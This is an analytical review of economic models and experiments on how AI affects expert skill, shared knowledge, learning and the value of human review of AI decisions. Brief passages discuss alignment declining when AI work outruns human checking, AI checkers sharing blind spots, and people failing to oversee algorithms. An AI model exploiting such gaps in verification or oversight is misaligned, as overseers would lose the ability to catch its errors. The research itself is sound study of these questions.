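With 1,000 units of machine work, alignment of 0.9 and 60% of the work verified, the harmful output is 40 units, and it rises to 70 if the verified share drops to 30%. With perfect alignment, there is no harmful output even if nobody checks the work. Checking would still raise useful output, because the model counts machine work as productive only if people have the resources to verify it.

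Catalini and colleagues assume that alignment falls whenever machines can do more than people can check, and that without human effort it eventually falls to nothing. This is a strong assumption. A system doesn't become misaligned just because nobody is checking it, although later versions might if companies trained them on whatever was easiest to measure.

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI to check AI because it will be cheap, but they worry that the two systems will share the same blind spots. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in 10% of tasks. If the checker misses one mistake in ten, only 1% of tasks end up with an undetected mistake. If it shares the first system's weaknesses, it might miss eight in ten, leaving undetected mistakes in 8% of tasks that the firm has recorded as checked. Catalini and colleagues assume a large penalty for shared errors but don't measure it,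 and much of their case for the scarcity of human checking depends on its size.

They also write that economic value "remains strictly capped" by how much people can verify. But in their equations, more verified machine work keeps raising output, with diminishing returns, even if people do no more steering and checking. If the human and machine parts carry equal weight, a hundred times as much verified machine work raises their combined output about tenfold.

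### Skill as a stock

An expert's experience behaves like water in a leaking tank, which practice refills. If someone loses 10% of a skill each year without practice, she has 59% of it left after five years and 48% after seven, so she loses half in under seven years. Catalini and colleagues use a similar rule. Each year experience grows by the amount of practice and shrinks by a fixed fraction *d*, so in the long run it settles at

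*S* = practice / *d*.

For example, let *d* be 10%, and suppose that experts spend half their working time on tasks that keep them in practice. Their experience settles at 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 units. If AI then takes over half of those tasks, their experience falls towards 2.5 units and, at a constant wage, the cost of a check rises from $200 towards $400. A firm that will pay no more than $300 stops checking after about 11 years, even though it never decided to get rid of its experts. To avoid this, the experts would have to spend about 8% of their working time on simulated practice.

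The same thing can happen to a whole profession if firms automate the routine work from which beginners learn. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop", and cite research showing that demand for entry-level workers is falling in jobs exposed to AI. Each firm saves money by not training juniors and loses little, since many of them would have left to work elsewhere. Established experts may speed up the process, because their corrections to an AI system become data for training its successor. They might all be better off if they all withheld their corrections, but each gains by selling before others do.

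A model that treats experience as a single stock hides the difference between deskilling, where workers lose a skill, and never-skilling, where new workers never learn it. If new members of a profession with forty-year careers stopped learning to check AI's work today, while older members stayed in practice, three quarters of the profession could still check it after ten years and none could after forty. Average skill would still look high for the first few years, when training would be easiest to restart.

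Catalini and colleagues conclude that people must augment themselves to keep control. Much of what they recommend is simulation training and tools that make AI's work easier to inspect, which is more practical than merging with machines. By their formula, a tool that reveals mistakes in half the time lowers the cost of checking as much as doubling everyone's experience. The checkers don't need to think as fast as the AI, provided they can find out soon enough that it was wrong.

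### Wages when machines can do all essential work

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, which would include checking. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Producing energy might be bottleneck work, and playing live music might be supplementary. As computing power expands, computers take over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work.

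In Restrepo's model, wages move towards the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, so they don't necessarily collapse. If replacing an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes computing power that could earn $20 elsewhere, her wage tends towards $20 an hour. But output keeps growing with computing power and wages don't keep up, so their share of the economy tends towards zero. If wages total $60 trillion in an economy of $100 trillion, and still total $60 trillion when the economy has grown to $6,000 trillion, their share has fallen from 60% to 1%.

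In Catalini and colleagues' model, by contrast, the people who steer and check machines keep a fixed share of income however much computing power grows, provided every input earns what it adds to output. This follows directly from the standard formula they chose for combining human and machine work, called Cobb-Douglas, just as Restrepo's result follows from his assumption that computers can do everything essential. The main difference between the two models is whether computers can do the checking and steering.

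In the world Restrepo models, a government could keep everyone comfortable by taxing AI companies, but people would no longer have the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

### How good advice could erode shared knowledge

Investing well requires general knowledge, such as how shares differ from government bonds, and knowledge of your own situation, such as when you will need the money. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) points out that people usually learn the two together, and what they learn adds to shared knowledge.

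Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In each period, a new generation decides how hard to study. Studying teaches each person about her own situation and adds a tiny amount to the community's general knowledge. Because almost all the benefit of that addition goes to others, people study less than would be best for everyone, even without AI. When AI gives each person accurate advice about her own situation, she sensibly studies less and still ends up better off, but the next generation inherits less general knowledge than she did.

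The model measures general knowledge by its precision, *X*, which is higher when the community's estimates are closer to the truth. From one generation to the next,

1 / *X*(next) = 1 / (*X* + *E*) + Σ²,

where *E* is what the generation's study adds and Σ² is how much the world changes in the meantime. If Σ² is 0.05 and *E* is 1, *X* stays at 4. If AI advice halves the amount people study, *X* gradually falls to about 2.9. In fact it falls further, because facts about your own situation are less useful when you have less general knowledge to apply them to, so people study even less.

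How far knowledge falls depends on how strongly people respond to rewards. Economists call this elasticity, and an elasticity of 4 means that a 1% fall in the reward for studying cuts study by about 4%. Acemoglu and colleagues show that below 4, knowledge settles at a lower level but doesn't vanish unless the AI becomes perfectly accurate. Above 4 there is a tipping point, and a community that starts with too little knowledge loses all of it. If the AI is accurate enough, every community above 4 loses all its knowledge, whatever it started with. People there still get excellent advice about their own situations but don't know enough to use it.

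The threshold of 4 comes from the model's formulas and should not be treated as a fact about people. When *X* is small, the reward for studying is proportional to √*X*. With an elasticity of ε, the amount people study is proportional to *X* to the power ε/2, but keeping knowledge steady takes study proportional to *X*². Study therefore falls short when ε is more than 4. If the reward were proportional to *X*, the threshold would be 2.

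Under the conditions they study, making the AI more accurate improves people's lives up to a best level of accuracy, then makes them worse. The Stone Center draws a bold policy from this: a temporary moratorium on AI that gives personal advice, to rebuild general knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. The cap would be hard to set because, in very large communities where collapse is possible, the best level is more than 80% of the level that destroys general knowledge. A regulator who set the cap 25% above the best level would cause the collapse. It would also be hard to tell a patient that her diagnosis was less accurate than it could have been, for the sake of people not yet born.

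Pooling what people learn looks like a better remedy, since it always helps in the model. But it may matter who does the pooling. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that an AI that combines people's beliefs can't reliably improve learning if it updates too quickly. In their model, replacing several specialised systems with one global system also makes people worse informed about at least one subject.

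The collapse depends on several assumptions:

- Knowledge of your own situation is worth nothing without general knowledge.
- People can't fully separate learning about themselves from learning about the world.
- General knowledge goes out of date.
- Nobody gains personally by adding to it.
- AI gives personal advice but adds no general knowledge.
- People cut their study sharply when the reward for it falls.

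The fifth assumption looks the weakest, since Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention that AI has helped scientists design new proteins. When they let AI produce some general knowledge, knowledge no longer falls to zero, though it can still fall a long way. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses the last assumption and criticizes summaries of the model for often leaving it out. It also describes a loop in which AI advice gets worse as the human knowledge behind it decays, whereas in the basic model the advice stays equally accurate. Worse advice would give people more reason to study, which might slow the decline in knowledge.

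In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model treats everyone in a generation as identical and has no overlap between generations. Real communities include old people who pass on what they know and enthusiasts who would study without any reward. If such people keep up a tenth of the original study whatever happens, then with the numbers used above, *X* never falls below about 1.4, roughly a third of its starting value. That rules out a complete collapse, but losing two thirds of a community's precision would still be serious.

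### Minds and machines changing together

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, model people's minds instead of their incentives. They use three variables. *X* is now fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, *Y* is crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill that people build up, and *Z* is the capability of machines. Without AI, the two human variables change each year according to

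d*X*/d*t* = 8.37 − 0.244*X* + 0.125*Y*

d*Y*/d*t* = 2.13 − 0.155*Y* + 0.161*X*.

Each ability fades on its own and supports the other. The two settle at about 88 and 105 on an IQ-like scale. Jolakoski and colleagues chose these levels to resemble those of a 60-year-old who had scored 100 on both at age 20.

AI can raise or lower any of the four coefficients on *X* and *Y*, and its influence grows with machine capability. If *R* is machine capability divided by the human level, AI has *R*⁴ / (1 + *R*⁴) of its maximum effect. Jolakoski and colleagues put a frontier model at 54% of the human level, which gives 8% of the maximum effect. A model at the human level would have 50%. On these assumptions, studies of today's users would show only a small part of AI's later effect.

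The outcome depends on the balance between harm and help. Suppose that AI makes fluid intelligence fade faster, by up to half, but also strengthens the way reasoning builds knowledge. With no further contribution to machine capability beyond what human abilities support, the model gives these long-run changes:

| Maximum boost to knowledge-building | Fluid intelligence | Crystallised intelligence |
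|---|---|---|
| 25% | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| 70% | −2.1 | +3.4 |
| 120% | +2.3 | +12.2 |

In general, both abilities decline if the proportional boost is smaller than the proportional harm, and both improve if the boost is more than 1.89 times the harm. In between, people know more but reason less well, a loss that a test of knowledge alone would not detect.

Under other settings, if AI weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge enough, the stable state disappears at some level of machine capability, and knowledge no longer settles at any positive value. As machine capability approaches that level, people recover more slowly from setbacks, which might in principle serve as a warning. With another combination of effects, the two abilities rise and fall in a cycle of about 31 years, with fluid intelligence ranging between 9 and 43. Scores like those would mean severe disability, so the cycle is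 better read as a mathematical curiosity than as a forecast.

Jolakoski and colleagues tried different values for AI's effects to see what would happen, rather than estimating them from data, because nobody has yet followed people's abilities through many years of AI use. Their variables are also very broad. A radiologist who forgets how to find fractures may do just as well as before on a test of general reasoning, so the model could leave out the kind of skill loss that matters most at work.

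### What could confirm or overturn the models

Some of the missing numbers would be fairly easy to get. To measure how far errors overlap, researchers could plant mistakes in AI-written work and count how many get past a person, a copy of the same AI and a rival company's AI. To get a rough idea of elasticity, they could give students AI tutors of differing accuracy and record how much each group studied. To estimate how fast skills fade, they could test experts without AI every year and record how much each had practised.

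Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell as people turned to chatbots. This fits their model, but it doesn't show that programmers collectively know less, since the site may already have answered many of the questions they stopped asking. Riva and colleagues call knowledge collapse a theoretical possibility that nobody has observed in an organisation. Catalini and colleagues predict that human work will shift towards checking, but support for this is weak so far. Margondai and colleagues find the shift in experiments but barely in labour-market data.

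If AI became reliable at verification, Catalini and colleagues' main result would no longer hold. Human checking would no longer be scarce, firms would have no commercial reason to train juniors as checkers, and wages would probably behave more as Restrepo describes. Knowledge collapse would also become less likely if the AI could test new general knowledge as well as personal advice. Jolakoski and colleagues' result would still hold, because people can get worse at reasoning however good the machines are. But the loss would do less damage.

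Wherever AI could reliably predict what people would choose, human judgement would lose the extra value that Agrawal and his colleagues see in it. The factory manager's preferences would still determine whether the system was right, but nobody would need to employ her to state them, so she might keep the right to decide but be unable to earn a living from it.

Either change would probably come first in work where mistakes show up quickly. An AI that checks computer code can build a track record within days. If mistakes take ten years to appear, as they may in investment, people would have to test the AI on old cases and hope that new cases resemble them.

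## Experiments on what people can do once AI help is removed

The models rest on assumptions about how AI affects learning, but researchers can also measure the effect. They let some people work with AI and others without it, then take the AI away and give everyone the same test. Some of these experiments have found that people learn less with AI, some have found that they learn more, and some have found no difference.

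### Why random assignment matters

If students who use AI for homework get lower exam marks than students who don't, AI may have stopped them learning, or weaker students may use it more often. Comparing each student's homework with her own exam doesn't isolate AI's effect either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored far higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. The assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and how much they counted, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from AI.

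If researchers randomly choose who gets AI, strong and weak students end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, so any later difference too large to be luck must come from the AI. The comparison is no longer reliable if the researchers exclude more people from one group than from the other, or if some of the people without AI secretly use it.

Random assignment also determines only who may use AI, not how they use it. Some participants ask for explanations and others ask for answers. Because they choose which to ask for, a difference in test scores between these groups may come from how they used AI or from how the groups already differed.

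### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In Experiment 1, people worked through 12 fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on correct answers.

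| Experiment | People counted | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in Experiment 1 is hard to trust. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, because someone who couldn't do fractions could still pass with the AI's answers. If the AI group had the same share of weak solvers as the control group, about 44 of them remained in the analysis. If those people had solved 10% of the test problems, the rest of the AI group would have solved about 72%, almost as many as the control group.

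Experiment 2 fixed this. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded only people who got all three wrong or failed the attention check, which removed 12 to 13% of each group. The control group also had a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, which disappeared when the other group lost the AI. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points, or about one fewer problem solved for every five or six people. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and it remained when Liu and colleagues counted only people who had solved all three easy problems. But the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

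Experiment 3 used reading comprehension questions about pairs of short texts, like those in American college entrance tests. People worked on five questions with or without AI, then three alone. On those last three, people who had used AI solved fewer and skipped more, and neither difference appears to be due to chance. Adults don't become much better readers over five questions, so the AI users probably did worse because they tried less hard, not because they had missed much practice.

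The skipped problems support the same conclusion. A skipped problem counts as unsolved, and skips make up about half of the shortfall in each of the three experiments. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who have just received instant answers come to feel that working unaided takes too long, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Both explanations are plausible, but the participants had nothing to gain from trying, and a student with an exam to pass might have made the effort. The test came immediately, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts an hour.

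At the end of Experiment 2, people in the AI group reported how they had used it. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems, while the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Liu and colleagues warn that this comparison does not establish that the way people used the AI caused the difference. The people who reported not using the AI at all solved 89%, but the controls, who also worked alone, solved only 77%. The non-users must have been better at fractions or more determined from the start, although this didn't show on the three easy problems. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

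### Pupils, programmers and puzzles

A school experiment comes closer to showing that the kind of help matters, because the researchers decided which kind each pupil got. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 1,000 pupils in Turkish high-school mathematics classes. Some practised with ordinary GPT-4, some with a guarded version that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. According to Riva and colleagues, pupils with the ordinary version got practice grades 48% higher than the controls, but scored 17% lower on a later exam without AI. The guarded version prevented most of that loss.

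This is probably the strongest evidence of harm, since it comes from a large experiment in real classes with a real exam. It covers one subject in one school system, and the pupils used a model that is now several years old. Pupils would still get no practice from copying a newer model's solutions, even though it would make fewer mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 working programmers. The research came out of Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant and so had no obvious interest in finding harm. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's main ideas and on reading and debugging code.

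Anthropic reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI, though the paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The average AI user did worse than about three quarters of the people without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI users did not finish significantly faster, since some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI. However, all 26 AI users completed both tasks, while four of the 26 others ran out of time.

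With only 26 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only very large effects, and any effects it does find are likely to be exaggerated. Shen and Tamkin also paid participants a flat fee and told them to work as fast as possible, so they had no reason to stop and learn. A programmer who expected to use Trio for the next year might have behaved differently.

Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping AI out of the control group. In their first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in another run after stricter warnings. The researchers switched to a different recruitment service and checked recordings of people's screens. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use outside AI, and anyone who ignored the request could have distorted the study's results in either direction.

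The evidence from logic puzzles is weaker. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 graduates puzzles in which five clues fix the order of six objects. In the 20-minute middle phase, a third of them worked alone, while the rest could pay to reveal the correct place of one object at a time. Each reveal cost one group about 1.5 cents and the other about 2.7 cents. The "AI" was a simulation that made no mistakes and gave no explanations, so it resembled an answer key more than a chatbot.

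When everyone worked alone again, the three groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help were slower. They took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who never had help and 87 for those who had paid more for it. Over the whole experiment, the group with cheap help also improved less on speed and accuracy combined than the group with no help, but that difference is significant only by a lenient statistical test.

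Wu and colleagues instead emphasise that people who asked for help did worse afterwards than people who didn't. But 33 of the 82 people who could ask never did, and those who found the puzzles hard probably asked more often. The researchers tried to correct for this by estimating each person's starting ability. After the correction, the number of requests made no clear difference, but people who spent more of their time working alone before asking improved more. A future experiment could reasonably test this by telling people how long to wait before asking.

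*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a small study by Kosmyna and colleagues, received far more publicity. They recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and reported weaker connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group. That group wrote without ChatGPT only in a final session, which just 18 people from all the groups attended.

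Liu and colleagues cite this study as an example of evidence limited by small samples. Lower brain activity while software writes an essay also doesn't show that the brain is damaged. In addition, the final session compared former ChatGPT users, who were writing unaided for the first time in the study, with people who had already done so three times. The results fit the idea that people think less when AI writes for them, but they provide very little evidence about lasting harm.

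### Experiments in which AI helped people learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that an ordinary chatbot can help students learn. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT. Everyone then took a short test without it, and about a week later, without warning, had to take another test and write a second essay.

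On the first test, students without access to AI answered 56% of the questions correctly, and access added 7 percentage points. A week later, the students who hadn't had access answered 50% correctly, and earlier access added 4 points. These gains are 0.28 and 0.21 standard deviations. About a third of the students with access never used ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was larger, at about 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations. Graders who didn't know which group a student belonged to also rated the second essay slightly higher if its writer had used AI the week before.

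The later results are less certain. If AI made no difference, a gain as large as the one on the second test would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Some students broke the rules on the first test, more often in the AI group, and leaving out those who admitted it reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the second test a week later, so its smaller gain is more trustworthy in that respect.

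Students judged the effects of AI poorly. Those who had worked without it guessed that it would have raised their second-test score by 25 points, about six times the real effect. Those who had used it scored higher on the first test but did not feel that they knew more.

AI designed for teaching has also done well. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial that Google and Eedi, a British online mathematics platform, ran with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered one of three kinds of help at random: a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with an AI tutor in which a human tutor checked every AI message before it was sent.

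| Correct answers | Written hint | Human tutor | AI, checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one later try on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The bottom row is the best measure of learning, because the question was new and the pupils answered it without help. The AI tutor clearly did better than the written hint. Its lead over human tutors could be luck, since the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The tutors sent about three quarters of the AI's messages unchanged. They most often made changes because the AI kept asking probing questions after the pupil had lost patience. The trial supports AI tutoring with an attentive adult present, but it doesn't show what happens when a 14-year-old uses it alone at home.

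In a study by Kestin and colleagues (2025), as reported by Riva and colleagues, 194 physics students took one lesson with a specially designed AI tutor and another in a class built around discussion and problem-solving. They learned more from the AI tutor, in less time. The experiment covered a single course and tested students straight after each lesson, but a well-run class is a demanding standard for comparison.

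At work, the results depend on who uses the AI. In the three-month trial of patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues (2026), an AI drafting assistant improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers'. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used the assistant did better than those who hadn't, but juniors who had used it did no better on average. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the AI's drafts, while the juniors simply accepted them. But in another experiment that Contractor and Reyes cite, adults with less education kept some of their gains on a later task without AI, so beginners don't always lose the benefit.

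Fan and colleagues (2025) found that students who used ChatGPT wrote better essays but did not learn significantly more or less than other students.

Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments that gave students AI while they learned and then tested them without it. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. So the claim that using AI generally stops people learning looks wrong. But many of the experiments tested special tutors, not the chatbots most students use, and some compared AI with written hints or other teaching rather than ordinary study. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which describes a trial of an AI tutor for British pupils revising for science exams, notes that there is still little evidence on such tools under ordinary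 school conditions.

### Why the results differ

How well people do without AI seems to depend a lot on whether they used it to understand the work or to avoid it. Contractor and Reyes read their students' chats and found that 61% of those who used ChatGPT used it only to help them work, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9% used it only to do the work for them. Students who had it do the work handed in much better first essays, but a week later they wrote no better than students who had never had AI. Those 9% were only about six students, and they chose to use it that way. Still, the same pattern appeared when Bastani and colleagues assigned the kind of help at random, and in most of the other experiments that steered people towards explanations or hints.

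The time students spend working may matter as much. At Middlebury, students had a fixed period and nearly everyone used all of it, so the AI users spent the time they saved on writing reading and searching more. At home, they might have spent it with friends. Strömberg and colleagues (2026) found that AI lowered exam scores among Chinese secondary pupils, mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as other pupils scored just as well. This comparison wasn't randomized either, but it suggests that AI could help students when they study under supervision and harm the same students when they study at home.

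Shen and Tamkin's AI users learned less than the participants without AI in about the same time, so spending less time on a task can't be the whole reason AI users learn less. They spent part of that time writing requests and reading the replies, while the others were finding their own mistakes.

The rewards also differed. Middlebury students earned tickets in a lottery with $100 prizes for correct answers, while people in Liu and colleagues' experiments earned nothing for theirs. People who let a chatbot solve fractions they don't care about may still think for themselves when the answer matters. But much schoolwork matters to pupils only because of the grade, and if they can get the grade by using AI, they lose their main reason to do the work.

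### Missed learning and lost skill

The AI users who did worse in these experiments had nearly always failed to gain a skill rather than lost one they already had. The programmers had never used Trio, the Middlebury students knew almost nothing about their topics, and the Turkish pupils were still learning the mathematics.

Even the adults in Liu and colleagues' study, who could already do fractions, probably didn't lose any skill. In Experiment 2, people who asked the AI for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final test than on the opening problems. But the final test was harder, and the controls, who had just practised without AI, only stayed level. The people who asked for answers had missed that practice, and they are very unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour.

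Missing some learning also doesn't amount to never-skilling. A programmer who learns little about Trio one afternoon can learn it the next day. She fails to become competent only if this happens week after week and nobody notices. Riva and colleagues say that most of the evidence covers minutes to weeks, and short effects can't simply be added together. The gain at Middlebury had roughly halved after a week, though that drop could be luck, and losses might fade too. Students who fail an exam may change how they use AI, or they may fall so far behind that they need it even more.

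Of these experiments, the trial of patent lawyers comes closest to testing mature skill, and the experienced lawyers improved. They still had to judge and correct the AI's drafts, which may have kept them in practice. In the best-known evidence of skill loss, doctors found fewer growths in colonoscopies done without AI after they had begun using it routinely, but the study did not assign AI use at random. None of these experiments has demonstrated deskilling, though it remains possible, and perhaps likely in jobs where AI takes over a task completely.

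A trial that could demonstrate that using AI erodes existing skills would have to last at least a year and start with people who were already good at their jobs, such as radiologists or accountants. Half would use AI freely and the rest would work without it. Researchers would test everyone without AI at the start and again every few months. A separate group of beginners would show whether AI stopped people from acquiring the same skills.

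Such a trial would need far more people than most of these experiments had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.2 standard deviations, it would need about 400 people in each group. The test at the beginning could cut that to about 200, because it would account for much of the difference between individuals. But colleagues share tips and passwords, so the researchers would probably have to assign whole offices or hospital departments to AI or no AI. People who work together tend to resemble each other, which could raise the number back to about 400.

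The tests would also have to separate lost skill from surprise and lack of effort. People should know in advance that the AI will be unavailable, get a few practice cases, and earn something for correct answers. At the end of the year, the AI group should work without AI for a month and then take a final test. If their scores recovered, they would only have been out of practice. If not, the loss would be serious, because a hospital couldn't expect its doctors to take over when the system failed.

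The hardest part would be keeping a control group without AI. A quarter or more of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's early runs failed to go an hour without it, and few employers would forbid it for a year. An employer introducing AI in stages could draw lots to decide which offices get it first and use the offices still waiting as the control group, but only until every office has it.

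## Experiments on whether human judgement improves AI decisions

Keeping people's skills in practice takes time and money, and it benefits patients or customers only if human judgement improves on what AI would decide alone. Catalini and colleagues expect human checking to become the economy's scarce resource, but scarcity doesn't show that checking improves decisions. Experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together often find that the pair beats the person but not the AI, which means there is no complementarity. A patient is then better off with a doctor who uses AI than with one who doesn't, but would do better still with the AI's answer alone.

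### When review helps

Suppose an AI gives the right answer with probability *a*, and a person reviews every answer. She corrects a share *h* of its errors, but also overturns a share *f* of its right answers. Their joint accuracy is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*.

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 900 right. If a reviewer corrects 40% of its 100 errors, she fixes 40 scans. If she also overturns 5% of its 900 right answers, she spoils 45. Together they get 895 right, five fewer than the AI alone, even though she catches many of its errors and rarely changes a right answer.

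Review raises accuracy only if

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The right-hand side is 9 when the AI is 90% accurate and 99 when it is 99% accurate. This reviewer's ratio is 8. She would add nearly 2 percentage points to the accuracy of an AI that was 85% accurate, but take about 4.5 points off one that was 99% accurate. She could become useful again by getting better at the task, or by overturning the AI only when she is very sure.

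Trusting the AI too much (automation bias) lowers *h*, and trusting it too little raises *f*. Margondai and colleagues describe both problems among radiologists, including an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. They also cite Green (2022), who examined 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. He concluded that people are largely unable to provide this oversight, and that the policies can create a false sense of security.

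### Which tasks gained and which lost

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Most of the AI systems were simpler than today's chatbots, so the results are partly out of date.

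The losses came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. The human-AI pair did worse than the stronger partner alone by 0.27 standard deviations on these tasks, but better by 0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 results concerned creation, but the difference between the two kinds of task is too large for chance to explain. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something involves both inspiration and routine filling-in, which gives each partner something to do.

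Whether people or the AI were better at the task on their own mattered even more. When people were better, the pair outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

One group of researchers used the same experimental design for several tasks, including identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews, and the AI was 73% accurate at both of these. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. People spotting fake reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they must have overturned at least 5% of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people will add least to AI at tasks where it has become better than they are, as seems to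 have happened with chess teams of people and machines.

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Dividing tasks this way more often might produce better results.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI only, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 it covered 420 papers, in which people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included a score for the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, so the problem has persisted with more capable models.

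Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways. The agents could have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. But the earlier analysis reached much the same result from almost entirely different experiments, so a large error is unlikely.

### Trials with newer models

Medicine has some of the clearest comparisons. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could consult the language model GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that graders marked the possible diagnoses, the reasons for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The doctors with GPT-4 scored only slightly better than the others, a difference small enough to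 be luck, while GPT-4 alone scored far better than either group.

*From Tool to Teammate* reports a later trial that organised the collaboration more carefully. Seventy clinicians used an AI system designed to work with them. The clinician and the AI assessed the case independently, and the AI then wrote a summary of where they agreed and disagreed. Some clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

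| Trial | Doctors with usual resources | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as an extra resource (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| AI gives its opinion first | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| AI gives its opinion second | 75% | 82% | 90% |

The careful design helped the clinicians a great deal. The remaining gap between them and the AI alone could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that the clinicians made the AI's answers worse, but it gives no sign that they improved them either.

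Other trials mainly test whether AI helps doctors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found a smaller benefit in radiology. Standard AI output improved accuracy by 5 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5, though either gain could be due to chance. The format of the advice made a large difference.

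Small trials can easily miss effects of this size. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a trial planned on the assumption that doctors' scores have a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. With that much variation, a trial would need about 360 doctors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain.

Written cases also favour the AI. Somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which facts to record, so the AI's score when it works "alone" depends partly on human work. A doctor gets no credit for thinking to ask about recent heavy lifting if the case already mentions it. The primary care study comes closer to ordinary practice because the AI worked during the consultation.

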